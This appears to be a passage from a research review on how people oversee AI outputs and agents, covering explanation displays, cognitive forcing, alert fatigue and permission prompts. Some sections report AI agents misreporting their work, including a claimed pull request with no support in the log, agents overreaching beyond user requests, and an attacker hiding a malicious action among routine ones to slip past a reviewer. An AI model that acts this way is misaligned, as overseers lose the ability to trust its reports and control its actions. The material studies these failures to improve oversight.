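The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement still got a tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

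The links may have encouraged people to consult the trace. All 12 participants used the text trace at some point, compared with half of those in the second study. But these were different people, and the trace was now part of the main display.

This study is limited as evidence about whether people check more, because the researchers told everyone to check. They didn't measure whether quicker checking would lead people to examine answers they would otherwise have accepted. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

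### Explanations that open by themselves

A tutoring experiment gives better evidence about people who would otherwise not look at explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, used the same program as the earlier study by Conati and colleagues. Students could press a button in the program to find out why they had received a hint. In the earlier study, students who disliked demanding mental work had paid less attention to these explanations. For the 2024 experiment, the researchers chose students who scored low on both enjoyment of such work and conscientiousness.

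Sixteen students had the original button. For another 23, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint. If they closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. Three of the 23 received no hints, which left 20.

Only 7 of the 16 students with the button pressed it, and 3 of those 7 went past the first page. Of the 20 whose explanations opened automatically, 14 opened further pages. After the researchers excluded outliers and people with missing eye-tracking data, the students with automatic explanations looked at them for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for those with the button.

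Of the nine students who had the button but never pressed it, three hadn't noticed it, four saw no need for an explanation, and two didn't want the distraction. Some of the first three would probably have looked if the button had been easier to see, and designers could make it more visible without opening anything automatically.

The effect of opening the page wore off quickly. Nearly all the students looked at the first page for at least five seconds when it first appeared, and some for about 40. By the fourth to sixth appearance, they looked for 0.8 to 5 seconds. This was partly sensible, because some of the content repeated. But a loan officer might see the same panel hundreds of times a month, so a display that holds attention for only three hints may not help her much.

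The message encouraging students to keep reading had less effect. Ten students saw it and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so they had good reason to close this one.

Students with automatic explanations also seemed to learn far more, making 70 per cent of the possible improvement between two tests, compared with 20 per cent for the others. This difference is suspiciously large, and explanations made no detectable difference to learning in the earlier study. The new study tested a different group of students, but its result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

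Bahel and colleagues call the automatic explanations personalised because they designed them for students with these traits. But they didn't test any other students, so we can't tell whether fitting the display to someone's personality works better than opening it automatically for everyone. Students also tended to rate the automatic page as more distracting and confusing than the button version, though this difference could be due to chance.

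### Maps of a model's reasoning

Many chatbots show the long reasoning text that a model produces before it answers, but people don't seem to read it much. In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 16 regular chatbot users how often they reviewed this text. Eleven said rarely or never, and one said always.

The researchers then tested Hippo, a display that breaks the reasoning into a tree of short topics. Users can edit or delete any topic, and the tree sometimes stops growing until they answer or skip a question. Participants felt more in control of the reasoning with Hippo than with editable plain text (5.75 versus 4.19 out of 7) and more aware of its assumptions (6.25 versus 4.69). One participant, who had skimmed the plain text in under a minute, reported paying more attention to the tree.

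Hippo's questions seem to have prompted much of this involvement, because participants rarely edited the tree unless Hippo had paused with a question. The study also couldn't measure whether anyone caught an error, because participants sought advice on personal dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food. After using the tree, seven participants felt more cautious about the model's final response and seven felt less cautious.

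In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a similar display that leaves the reasoning as it is but adds an overview. A second AI model divides the reasoning into phases and summarises each one, with the original text a few clicks away. The 18 participants tried two versions of this display and the plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". They tended to describe the model's strategy better with the display than with the plain text, and reported less effort.

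Participants were no better at judging whether the model's answer was right when they used ReTrace. Of the 18, 17 judged correctly with the plain text, compared with 16 and 17 with the two versions of ReTrace. ReTrace didn't clearly save time either. The questions were easy, so it had almost no room to help. One asked how many hair clips someone sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.

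*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) provides a harder test. Eighty people online checked a model's solutions to four maths problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. Forty-three people saw ordinary reasoning, while the other 37 saw reasoning divided into steps, each with all the information needed to check it. The second group could also click on a step to highlight the earlier steps it depended on.

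People rated the divided version as easier to use and more useful, but they judged only 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary version. Only 13 of the 37 people given the divided version recognised at least one of the two errors, compared with 24 of the 43 given the ordinary version. Both differences could be due to chance, but both favour the ordinary version. One possible reason is that each step had to repeat its context, which made the text about three times as long. Each step was easier to check, but there was much more to read.

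### Links that few people click

Data from everyday web searches suggest that few people who doubt a summary will click through to the evidence, although displays like ReTrace rely on them doing so. Google puts an AI-written summary, with links to its sources, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share. According to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*, these adults clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits.

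People also clicked on ordinary results less often when Google showed a summary, in 8 per cent of searches compared with 15 per cent without one. The data cover nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of questions that get them.

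People searching the web aren't overseers, and most of them have little reason to check something like the result of an old football match. Still, 1 per cent is far below the rates that researchers find in experiments. When Villavicencio and colleagues gave people medical answers without scores, the participants clicked on links for more than half of the questions. Those participants knew that researchers were studying them, and half of the answers were wrong. Overseers probably check at a rate somewhere between those of the two groups, but a company that adds links to an AI tool shouldn't assume that its staff will use them.

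### When the agent writes the summary

The main objection to making evidence easier to read is that someone has to decide what to leave out. In the Magentic-UI studies, researchers wrote the summaries by hand. In everyday use, the agent usually writes its own report, and it may omit what the overseer needs to know. The overseer may then spend more time checking but learn less. Under the break-even rule, checking becomes less worthwhile if a summary cuts the time per check to a quarter but the chance of finding an error to a fifth.

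In the coding sessions analysed in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, these reports left out most of what the agent had done. The researchers gave each report to an AI model and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, to test how much a reader could infer. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A developer who knows the project might do better, but the study had no human readers.

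A developer can't use an incomplete report as a warning sign, because the reports were nearly as incomplete when the work went well. In sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the report left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. The model's reconstructions were also equally poor whether or not the agent had followed its plan.

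Leaving actions out of a report is often harmless, and the study doesn't measure how many of the missing actions mattered. Only 5.3 per cent of the claims in the reports were about what the agent hadn't done, although several participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted to know what it had failed to find.

Some of the claims were also unsupported. In one session the agent reported that it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project), but its log contained only commands that searched for and read existing material. The researchers checked by hand 99 claims that simple rules had failed to match to the log, and found a supporting action for only 36. These were the harder cases, so the figure doesn't mean that most claims in agents' reports are false.

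### Linking the summary to the record

The usual reply to this objection is that a summary should link to the raw evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* recommends this and distinguishes two kinds of claim. A claim about an action, such as "I edited the login page", can link to the command that made the edit. A claim about a result, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a link to whatever confirmed it, such as a test run after the edit. If the log contains no such test, the interface could mark the claim as unconfirmed.

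This marking could help more than the links, because a developer would see it without clicking. With links alone, she has to become suspicious before she finds out that there was no test.

But the marks have to be reliable, and the study suggests this is difficult. The researchers had an AI model judge the same 99 claims that a person checked by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The person found no support for 63 of the claims, but the model accepted 37 of those. An interface relying on this model would have left more than half of the unsupported claims unmarked, and a developer could easily take a missing mark as a sign that someone had checked the claim. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one might do better. They treated the poor agreement as a failed validation and drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

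Links to the trace also don't help if the trace is wrong. The participant with the pizza order read the agent's record of the cart, but would have found the mistake only by looking at the cart itself. Where possible, links should lead to something the agent didn't write, such as the web page, the changed file or the output of a test.

Links can't reveal what a report leaves out, because there is no claim to attach them to. To find omissions, an overseer needs a list that comes from the log rather than from the agent. Part of that list would be easy to produce. The researchers used fixed patterns to search the 355,942 logged actions for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and found 1,148, or about one for every five sessions. The patterns would miss a deletion inside a script, but they match so few commands that a developer would have time to read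 them all.

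## Does making people stop and think get them to look?

Designers can also make it harder to accept an output without checking it. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step that makes people think before they can accept the output, such as waiting or having to give their own answer first. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act on a first impression.

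In the main experiment on AI advice, people followed wrong advice less often when they were made to stop and think. They may have done so by relying more on their own judgement rather than by looking harder at the AI's explanations. Reminders to verify had no detectable effect unless they told people something about the system's errors.

### How forcing changes the cost of accepting

Each form of forcing makes it take more effort to accept an AI's output without checking, or makes checking take less effort by comparison, but an overseer who doesn't want to think can get around any of them.

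| Step | Effect on costs | How to avoid thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then see the AI's answer | The overseer has already done the task, so comparing answers takes little extra effort | Enter a careless first answer |
| Wait before the AI's answer appears | The time passes anyway, so studying the case costs nothing extra | Look at something else |
| Ask for the AI's answer | Accepting takes a click, and working alone becomes the default | Click every time |
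| Answer a question about the output | Accepting takes a reply, which may depend on the evidence | Guess |

The loan officer in the earlier example skips a two-minute check because it saves her only 36 seconds on average. Suppose the screen shows her the applicant's bank statement but hides the AI's income figure for 90 seconds. If she reads the statement while she waits, she needs only another 30 seconds to finish the check, which is less than the 36 seconds it saves her. But the waits add up to 25 hours over 1,000 files, and the bank gains nothing if she spends that time on her phone.

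### Replacing ingredients

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove in three quarters of the meals.

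In the ordinary designs, participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. One of these designs also showed a confidence score when the AI's confidence was low. In the forcing designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
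|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: removed the ingredient it suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: both choices right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All meals: both choices right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Making people stop and think reduced overreliance on the AI by a quarter when the researchers counted only the ingredient that people removed. When they counted both choices together, overreliance fell from 30 to 26 per cent, which could easily be chance. People without any AI still did much better than those made to stop and think on the meals that the AI got wrong.

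Forcing didn't improve accuracy over all the meals, apparently because people rejected some good advice along with the bad. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 per cent with forcing. Buçinca and colleagues don't report this comparison, though, and the difference may not be real.

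The experiment measured people's choices, not whether they looked at the explanations. The paper gives no figures for how long people spent on the explanations or how often they clicked to see them. The three forcing designs produced similar results, so there is no good reason to prefer one.

*To Trust or to Think* is often cited for finding that the most effective designs were the least popular, but that conclusion relies on correlations. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This may be due to differences between people rather than designs, since someone who trusts an AI will probably follow it on any screen. Participants did rate the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

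Forcing seemed to help people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 per cent, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent). People who enjoy demanding mental work liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others rated both about equally.

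### Learning as a sign of reading

Someone who has thought about an explanation should remember some of it. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) used this idea to test whether people had processed what an AI told them. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each nutrition fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, was relevant to three questions spread through the session. Participants answered the first question alone, the second with help, and the third alone.

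The researchers ran a separate experiment for each kind of help. The table shows average improvement since the first question, as a share of the possible improvement. The last column covers questions where the same participants had no AI and learned only whether their answers were right.

| Help with the second question | People | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Afterwards, without AI |
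|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer and explanation | 251 | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's answer and explanation | 268 | 39% | 12% | 16% |
| Explanation only | 221 | 42% | 34% | 14% |

People chose better with each of the three kinds of help, but they learned a detectable amount only from the explanation without an answer. A repeat with at least 270 people found the same result. People who read the same explanations as feedback after answering improved by 32 to 35 per cent, so the explanations weren't too hard to learn from.

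The second experiment matters most here because it used one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues had tested. Answering first didn't seem to make people process the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on what they already know. But people can't find an error this way if the only sign of it is in the explanation or the underlying data.

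When the screen shows only an explanation, people have no answer to accept, so they have to read the explanation if they want any help. This seems the most promising way to get an explanation read, but the AI in these experiments was always right, so they can't show whether people would notice a wrong explanation or just draw the wrong conclusion from it. Green arrows, which may have drawn people's eyes, also pointed to the explanation in this version and to the answer in the others. Showing only the explanation also suits advice better than agents, since a developer can't approve a command she can't see.

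### Six aids and an unclear measure

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared six decision aids by how much people engaged with them. They asked 108 people online, 18 for each aid, to choose 20 times which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. Participants chose alone, then saw an AI's choice and could change their answer, then saw one of the aids and could change it again. The aids were a written explanation, labelled pictures, confidence levels, a request to rate one's own confidence and the AI's, questions written by an AI, and a chart of past performance.

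The paper gives one figure for the "engagement change" between the first and second stages and another for the first and third, but never defines engagement. For confidence levels, the figure fell from 0.183 to 0.033, which the researchers describe as an increase in engagement. They report no clicks, gaze or reading times, so their results don't show which aids people looked at.

The results for performance are also inconsistent. Written explanations, confidence levels and charts improved accuracy according to the summary, but one passage in the results lists labelled pictures and confidence levels instead. The AI's questions may have reduced accuracy according to the summary, but improved it according to the discussion. Only confidence levels improved accuracy in every account. However, that display included an estimate of the participant's own confidence, calculated by an AI model that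 had been given the correct answer, so a low figure could have been a hint.

The clearest data come from the stage before any aid appeared, when everyone had already given their own answer. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its choice in 42 per cent of cases where it was right (200 of 481) and 46 per cent where it was wrong (94 of 203). Answering first let them notice the disagreement, but it didn't help them work out who was right. They had no explanation to consult at that stage, so this result applies only to answering first without one.

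The questions did expose some errors. Some mentioned pizza when there was none on the plate, and one participant who noticed was more inclined to choose the other meal. A question can reveal a system's mistake if people compare the question with the evidence. Asking questions also helped in an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots. People judged information better when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave a causal explanation.

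### Telling people to verify

A reminder to check takes less time than a forced wait, but it makes it no harder to ignore the evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes an experiment in which 144 students flew a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid told them when to press. They knew that it sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

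The aid told participants six times to press a button when the gauges or map showed that they shouldn't, and they obeyed an average of 3.25 times. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did having a second person help monitor the screen. Checking took little more than a glance, because the gauges and map were on the same screen as the aid's messages. But the joystick task needed constant attention, and participants may have been reluctant to look away from it even briefly.

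Skitka also varied the students' training. Students told that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those told that they must check it followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group learned that people tend to over-rely on automation and how to avoid doing so, and followed only 2.59. This group had also been told to check the aid, so the added benefit seems to have come from knowing what could go wrong. None of the training helped students notice events that the aid had failed to announce.

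Unsurprisingly, the word "Verify" had little effect. It appeared beside both right and wrong instructions, so it didn't help the students tell which ones needed checking, and they could ignore it without penalty. A standard chatbot warning that an answer may contain mistakes has the same two weaknesses.

### Telling people that they are responsible

In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer and colleagues measured checking directly. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two and underrated one. Participants could spot these errors only by opening the applicants' background pages.

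One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| Average per person | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
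|---|---|---|---|
| First job: detailed background pages opened | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Second job: time on transcripts of applicants' chats | 15 seconds | 32 seconds | 18 seconds |
| First job: right applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Second job: right applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. People who read the responsibility notice said they felt more responsible, but the notice had no detectable effect on their checking.

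The extra checking didn't lead to better choices. In the second job, most of it was spent on the chat transcripts, where the errors could not be found. The task was also fairly easy, which left little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more background pages chose better applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The group that had read the warning rated their own decisions more highly than the group with basic instructions, although their choices were no better.

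Earlier flight-simulator experiments by Skitka and colleagues were more encouraging. According to Kupfer and colleagues, participants held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy checked the automation more and made better decisions. One possible reason for the difference is that students in any experiment may already expect to be evaluated, so telling them so adds little. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable only for the outcome.

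In the cost-benefit account, responsibility makes an overseer check more only if it increases the loss she expects from missing an error. A sentence about the law doesn't increase that expected loss if nobody reviews her decisions. She would have a stronger reason to look if her employer read a sample of case files and asked what evidence she had consulted.

### Planted errors in everyday work

Employers can also give people a reason to look by planting errors in the work they check. In airport X-ray screening, software adds fake images of weapons or explosives to scans of real passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat wasn't real. Kupfer and colleagues suggest something similar for AI tools, which could make deliberate errors and point them out when people miss them.

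The loan officer's case shows how many planted errors this might take. Her system gets 2 per cent of incomes wrong, but checking is worth her time only if the rate is above 6.7 per cent. If the bank plants an error in one file in 20, 6.9 per cent of her files will contain an error. Checking every file is then worth her time, as long as missing a planted error is as bad for her as missing a real one. The penalty for missing a planted error could be an hour of retraining, for example. Yin and colleagues' proposal to pay people for catching planted errors relies on the same idea.

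Planted errors also let an employer measure what share of them each overseer catches in her normal work. But if the planted errors are cruder than real ones, people may learn to spot only the planted ones. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one kind of failure didn't carry over to another.

Planting errors is also riskier in some jobs than in others. A fake gun in an X-ray image disappears at the press of a button, but a fake drug dose could reach a patient if the software fails to remove it. A hospital could reduce this risk by planting errors in copies of old cases, although doctors may then recognise the tests.

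### Time, habit and lost good advice

Friction slows every case, even though only a few contain errors. Suppose the bank adds a 30-second wait to 1,000 files, 20 of which contain an error, and the loan officer responds as people did in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. She would follow about three fewer wrong figures, and the waits would add up to more than eight hours. If each error she follows takes up ten hours of people's time in total, the wait is still worthwhile. But if she also accepted correct figures 5 percentage points less often, she would reject about 50 more of them, and dealing with those could easily cancel the benefit.

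This is probably too pessimistic, because the AI in the experiment was wrong a quarter of the time and people had good reason to doubt it. Given those results, forcing people to stop and think improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. That threshold would be much lower if people rejected good advice less often. It also matters less where accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice, as with drug doses, where rechecking a safe dose takes a minute but accepting a dangerous one can kill.

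Forcing people to stop and think may also fail to change their decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects, but cites only one study for this.

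Forcing people to stop and think may work even less well once they are used to it. Participants took about 15 minutes to complete the study by Buçinca and colleagues, and typically six minutes for the one by Gajos and Mamykina. Neither study was long enough to test how people treat a delay they have already sat through many times. Permission prompts offer some evidence, since they also make people stop before an action goes ahead, and Claude Code users approve nearly all of them. A wait is harder to click through than a prompt, but people can still do something else while they wait.

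Users may also resist being made to stop and think. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may prefer systems that don't reduce overreliance, and a company that sells AI tools has little reason to add steps its customers dislike. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which studies ways to make users think about the plans an AI writing assistant proposes, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

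One response is to add friction only where it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest predicting when forcing someone to stop and think would improve the final decision, based on the AI's uncertainty and the person's willingness to think hard. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes using the person's trust in the system instead. The system estimates this trust after each interaction and steps in only when it is very high or very low. When trust is low, for example, the system gives extra information supporting its recommendation.

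The AI's uncertainty alone may be a poor guide to when the loan officer should be made to pause. She already has good reason to check files with low confidence scores, so making her wait there would mostly waste time. A pause could change more decisions on files that look safe to her but where an AI error would greatly harm the applicant. A bank could identify some of these files by the size of the loan, without predicting the AI's errors or the officer's state of mind.

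## Do people look harder when they are asked less often?

Designers can make fewer requests and hope that people read them properly, instead of making each request harder to approve without reading. There is good evidence that people respond to a smaller share of requests as the number grows, but much less evidence that they look harder when requests become rare. Asking less often also helps only if the software is good at choosing what to ask about.

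### Habituation

*Habituation* means responding less to something after seeing it repeatedly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging experiment in which activity in visual areas dropped the second time people saw a security warning, then kept falling with each repetition. Habituation can also carry over to new warnings that look similar, according to research cited in *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021). Permission prompts look much the same whether a command lists a folder or deletes it, so each harmless prompt may weaken the response to a dangerous one.

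People's response to a repeated warning recovers after a break, and it declines more slowly if the warning's appearance changes. But a more noticeable prompt doesn't give people more reason to read the command.

Habituation is hard to distinguish from learning that a system is reliable. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1 per cent of these pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second. Their comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

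Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have approved more without inspecting less. This argument doesn't rule out learned trust, since someone who has learned that errors are rare has good reason to inspect less. Better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on, and the researchers, who had no direct measure of code quality, accept that the agents may have improved.

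### Reminders in primary care

Hospitals and clinics have struggled with repeated alerts for much longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, in which so many alerts arrive together that the important ones are hard to pick out. The other is desensitisation, in which the same alert loses its effect over time, much as in habituation. They used records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013, covering about 1.3 million reminders for tasks such as offering a flu vaccine.

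Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30 per cent lower in relative terms for each additional reminder per visit, for example 14 per cent instead of 20. Acceptance was also 10 per cent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference.

A fall of this size can cancel the benefit of extra reminders. If clinicians who get two reminders per visit accept 25 per cent of them, they would accept 17.5 per cent at three per visit and about 12 per cent at four. Over 100 visits, that would be 50, 53 and 49 accepted reminders, so doubling the number of reminders would not increase the number accepted.

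These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't show what would happen if one clinician received fewer reminders. Acceptance also doesn't measure attention, since a doctor may read four reminders but have time to act on only one.

Ancker and colleagues did not find that clinicians became desensitised to new reminders. Only one of the six they studied lost its effect after an early peak, and it was for flu vaccines, which many patients had already had by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and clinicians who typically saw over 4,000 reminders a year may have stopped noticing the format long before these were introduced. In an earlier trial they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical study fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

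When people override a smaller share of alerts after some are removed, it is hard to tell whether they are looking harder at the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists overrode 93 per cent of alerts before their hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86 per cent afterwards, so the share they heeded doubled from 7 to 14 per cent. But if the hospital had removed half of the alerts, all of them ones that pharmacists always overrode, the share would have doubled without anyone reading more carefully.

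### Attention as a budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget that an agent's requests use up. In the model, the chance that the reviewer correctly stops a dangerous action depends on how many requests she has already handled:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of the request and *C* is her capacity. If *C* is 25, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 60 per cent at the 45th and 20 per cent at the 65th, where it stays.

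Suppose an agent takes 60 actions in a day and every tenth one is dangerous. If a reviewer has to approve all 60, her chances of stopping the six dangerous ones are, in order, 100, 100, 90, 70, 50 and 30 per cent, so she stops 4.4 of them on average. Now suppose software asks her to approve only the 25 actions it rates riskiest, and she catches every dangerous action among them. She stops five if the 25 include five of the dangerous actions, but if they include only four, asking her about everything would have been safer. Asking less often therefore helps only when the software is good enough at identifying dangerous actions.

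Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, and a language model scored the risk of each. With a capacity of 25, 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through when the system asked about 64 per cent of all actions, and 57 per cent got through when it asked about every action. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40 per cent of the time when the system asked about 88 per cent of routine actions, and never when it asked about 26 per cent.

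None of these results comes from observing human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and states that the main result follows from assuming that reviewers tire. Turan was also the only person to label the actions, and the "reviewers" whose disagreements the paper measures were three characters played by a language model.

The model also overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform. Anthropic's paid testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so shorter sessions would probably not prevent most of the misses. But if the testers' habit of approving came from their ordinary work, months of less frequent prompts might help more than one short session.

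### A simulated day with 18 actions

Yan compared different ways of asking in a study of 113 people in the United States with no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

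One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let eight actions through and asked the participants about the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, choosing for each whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never act.

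| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when shown in a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated review is the most direct test of whether people look harder when asked less often. Participants in this group knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, and seven of their ten prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for the first group. They had more reason to suspect each prompt but approved slightly more of the overreach, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the session took only about 11 minutes, so the first group had little time to tire, and nobody stood to lose real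 money or privacy.

Rules written in advance blocked less overreach than approval of each action, by 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32). Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. In 56 cases, they had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something but had written a rule that let it ask. They later changed their minds and approved 24 of those actions.

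The comparison between 40 and 67 per cent is exploratory and does not show that writing rules made people more permissive. People with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask first", and those who had chosen "never" would probably have refused. But this sorting can't explain the whole gap. If we include the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60 per cent of the overreach went ahead, which is 20 points more than with approval of each action, and we can't determine the reason from this experiment.

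Overreach isn't always harmful. Almost everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many people would welcome that from a human assistant.

### Choosing what to ask about

Agents could ask people to approve whole plans rather than single commands, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, where an agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. A person can then judge how the changes fit together, but only after the agent has made them, so this suits work that is easy to undo.

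Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed makes sense. Under Claude Code's automated check, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect the edits and reverse them later. A classifier checks shell commands and other actions that could do more damage. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. This rule brings in a person when the agent is stuck, which may not be when the stakes are highest.

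In Anthropic's tests, a quick first filter flagged about 93 per cent of real actions in which an agent had overstepped, along with 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. A slower second check cleared most of the false alarms, and the two together blocked 83 per cent of the overstepping actions. These results suggest that a person replacing the second check would have to refuse about nine in ten of the overstepping actions that reached her to match that 83 per cent.

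Hospitals sort alerts too, by interrupting clinicians only for serious ones or by training software to suppress those that a prescriber tends to ignore. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that these methods were feasible in single-site studies. Training software on ignored alerts carries the same risk as training it on tired developers' approvals.

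Even a well-chosen request doesn't help if the overseer can't tell what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could do almost anything. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

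Some of the choices that matter most would never trigger a permission prompt. An agent analysing data might drop incomplete records without running any dangerous command, which changes the population that the results describe. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed a method that finds such decisions and shows them to the user with the evidence. Fixed rules group the entries in an agent's record into activities, such as a request, the action taken and the response, and link each to its source. A language model then compares these activities with the user's requirements and flags decisions that the user should check.

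Sun and colleagues tested eight models, partly on real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only the record from before the objection. The method improved seven models' scores for identifying the decision at issue, but the best score was only about 0.52 out of 1. An overseer who looked only at flagged decisions would therefore miss many she would have objected to. The researchers give five worked cases to illustrate how the flags might help people, but they didn't test whether people make better decisions with them.

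### Should software handle the routine approvals?

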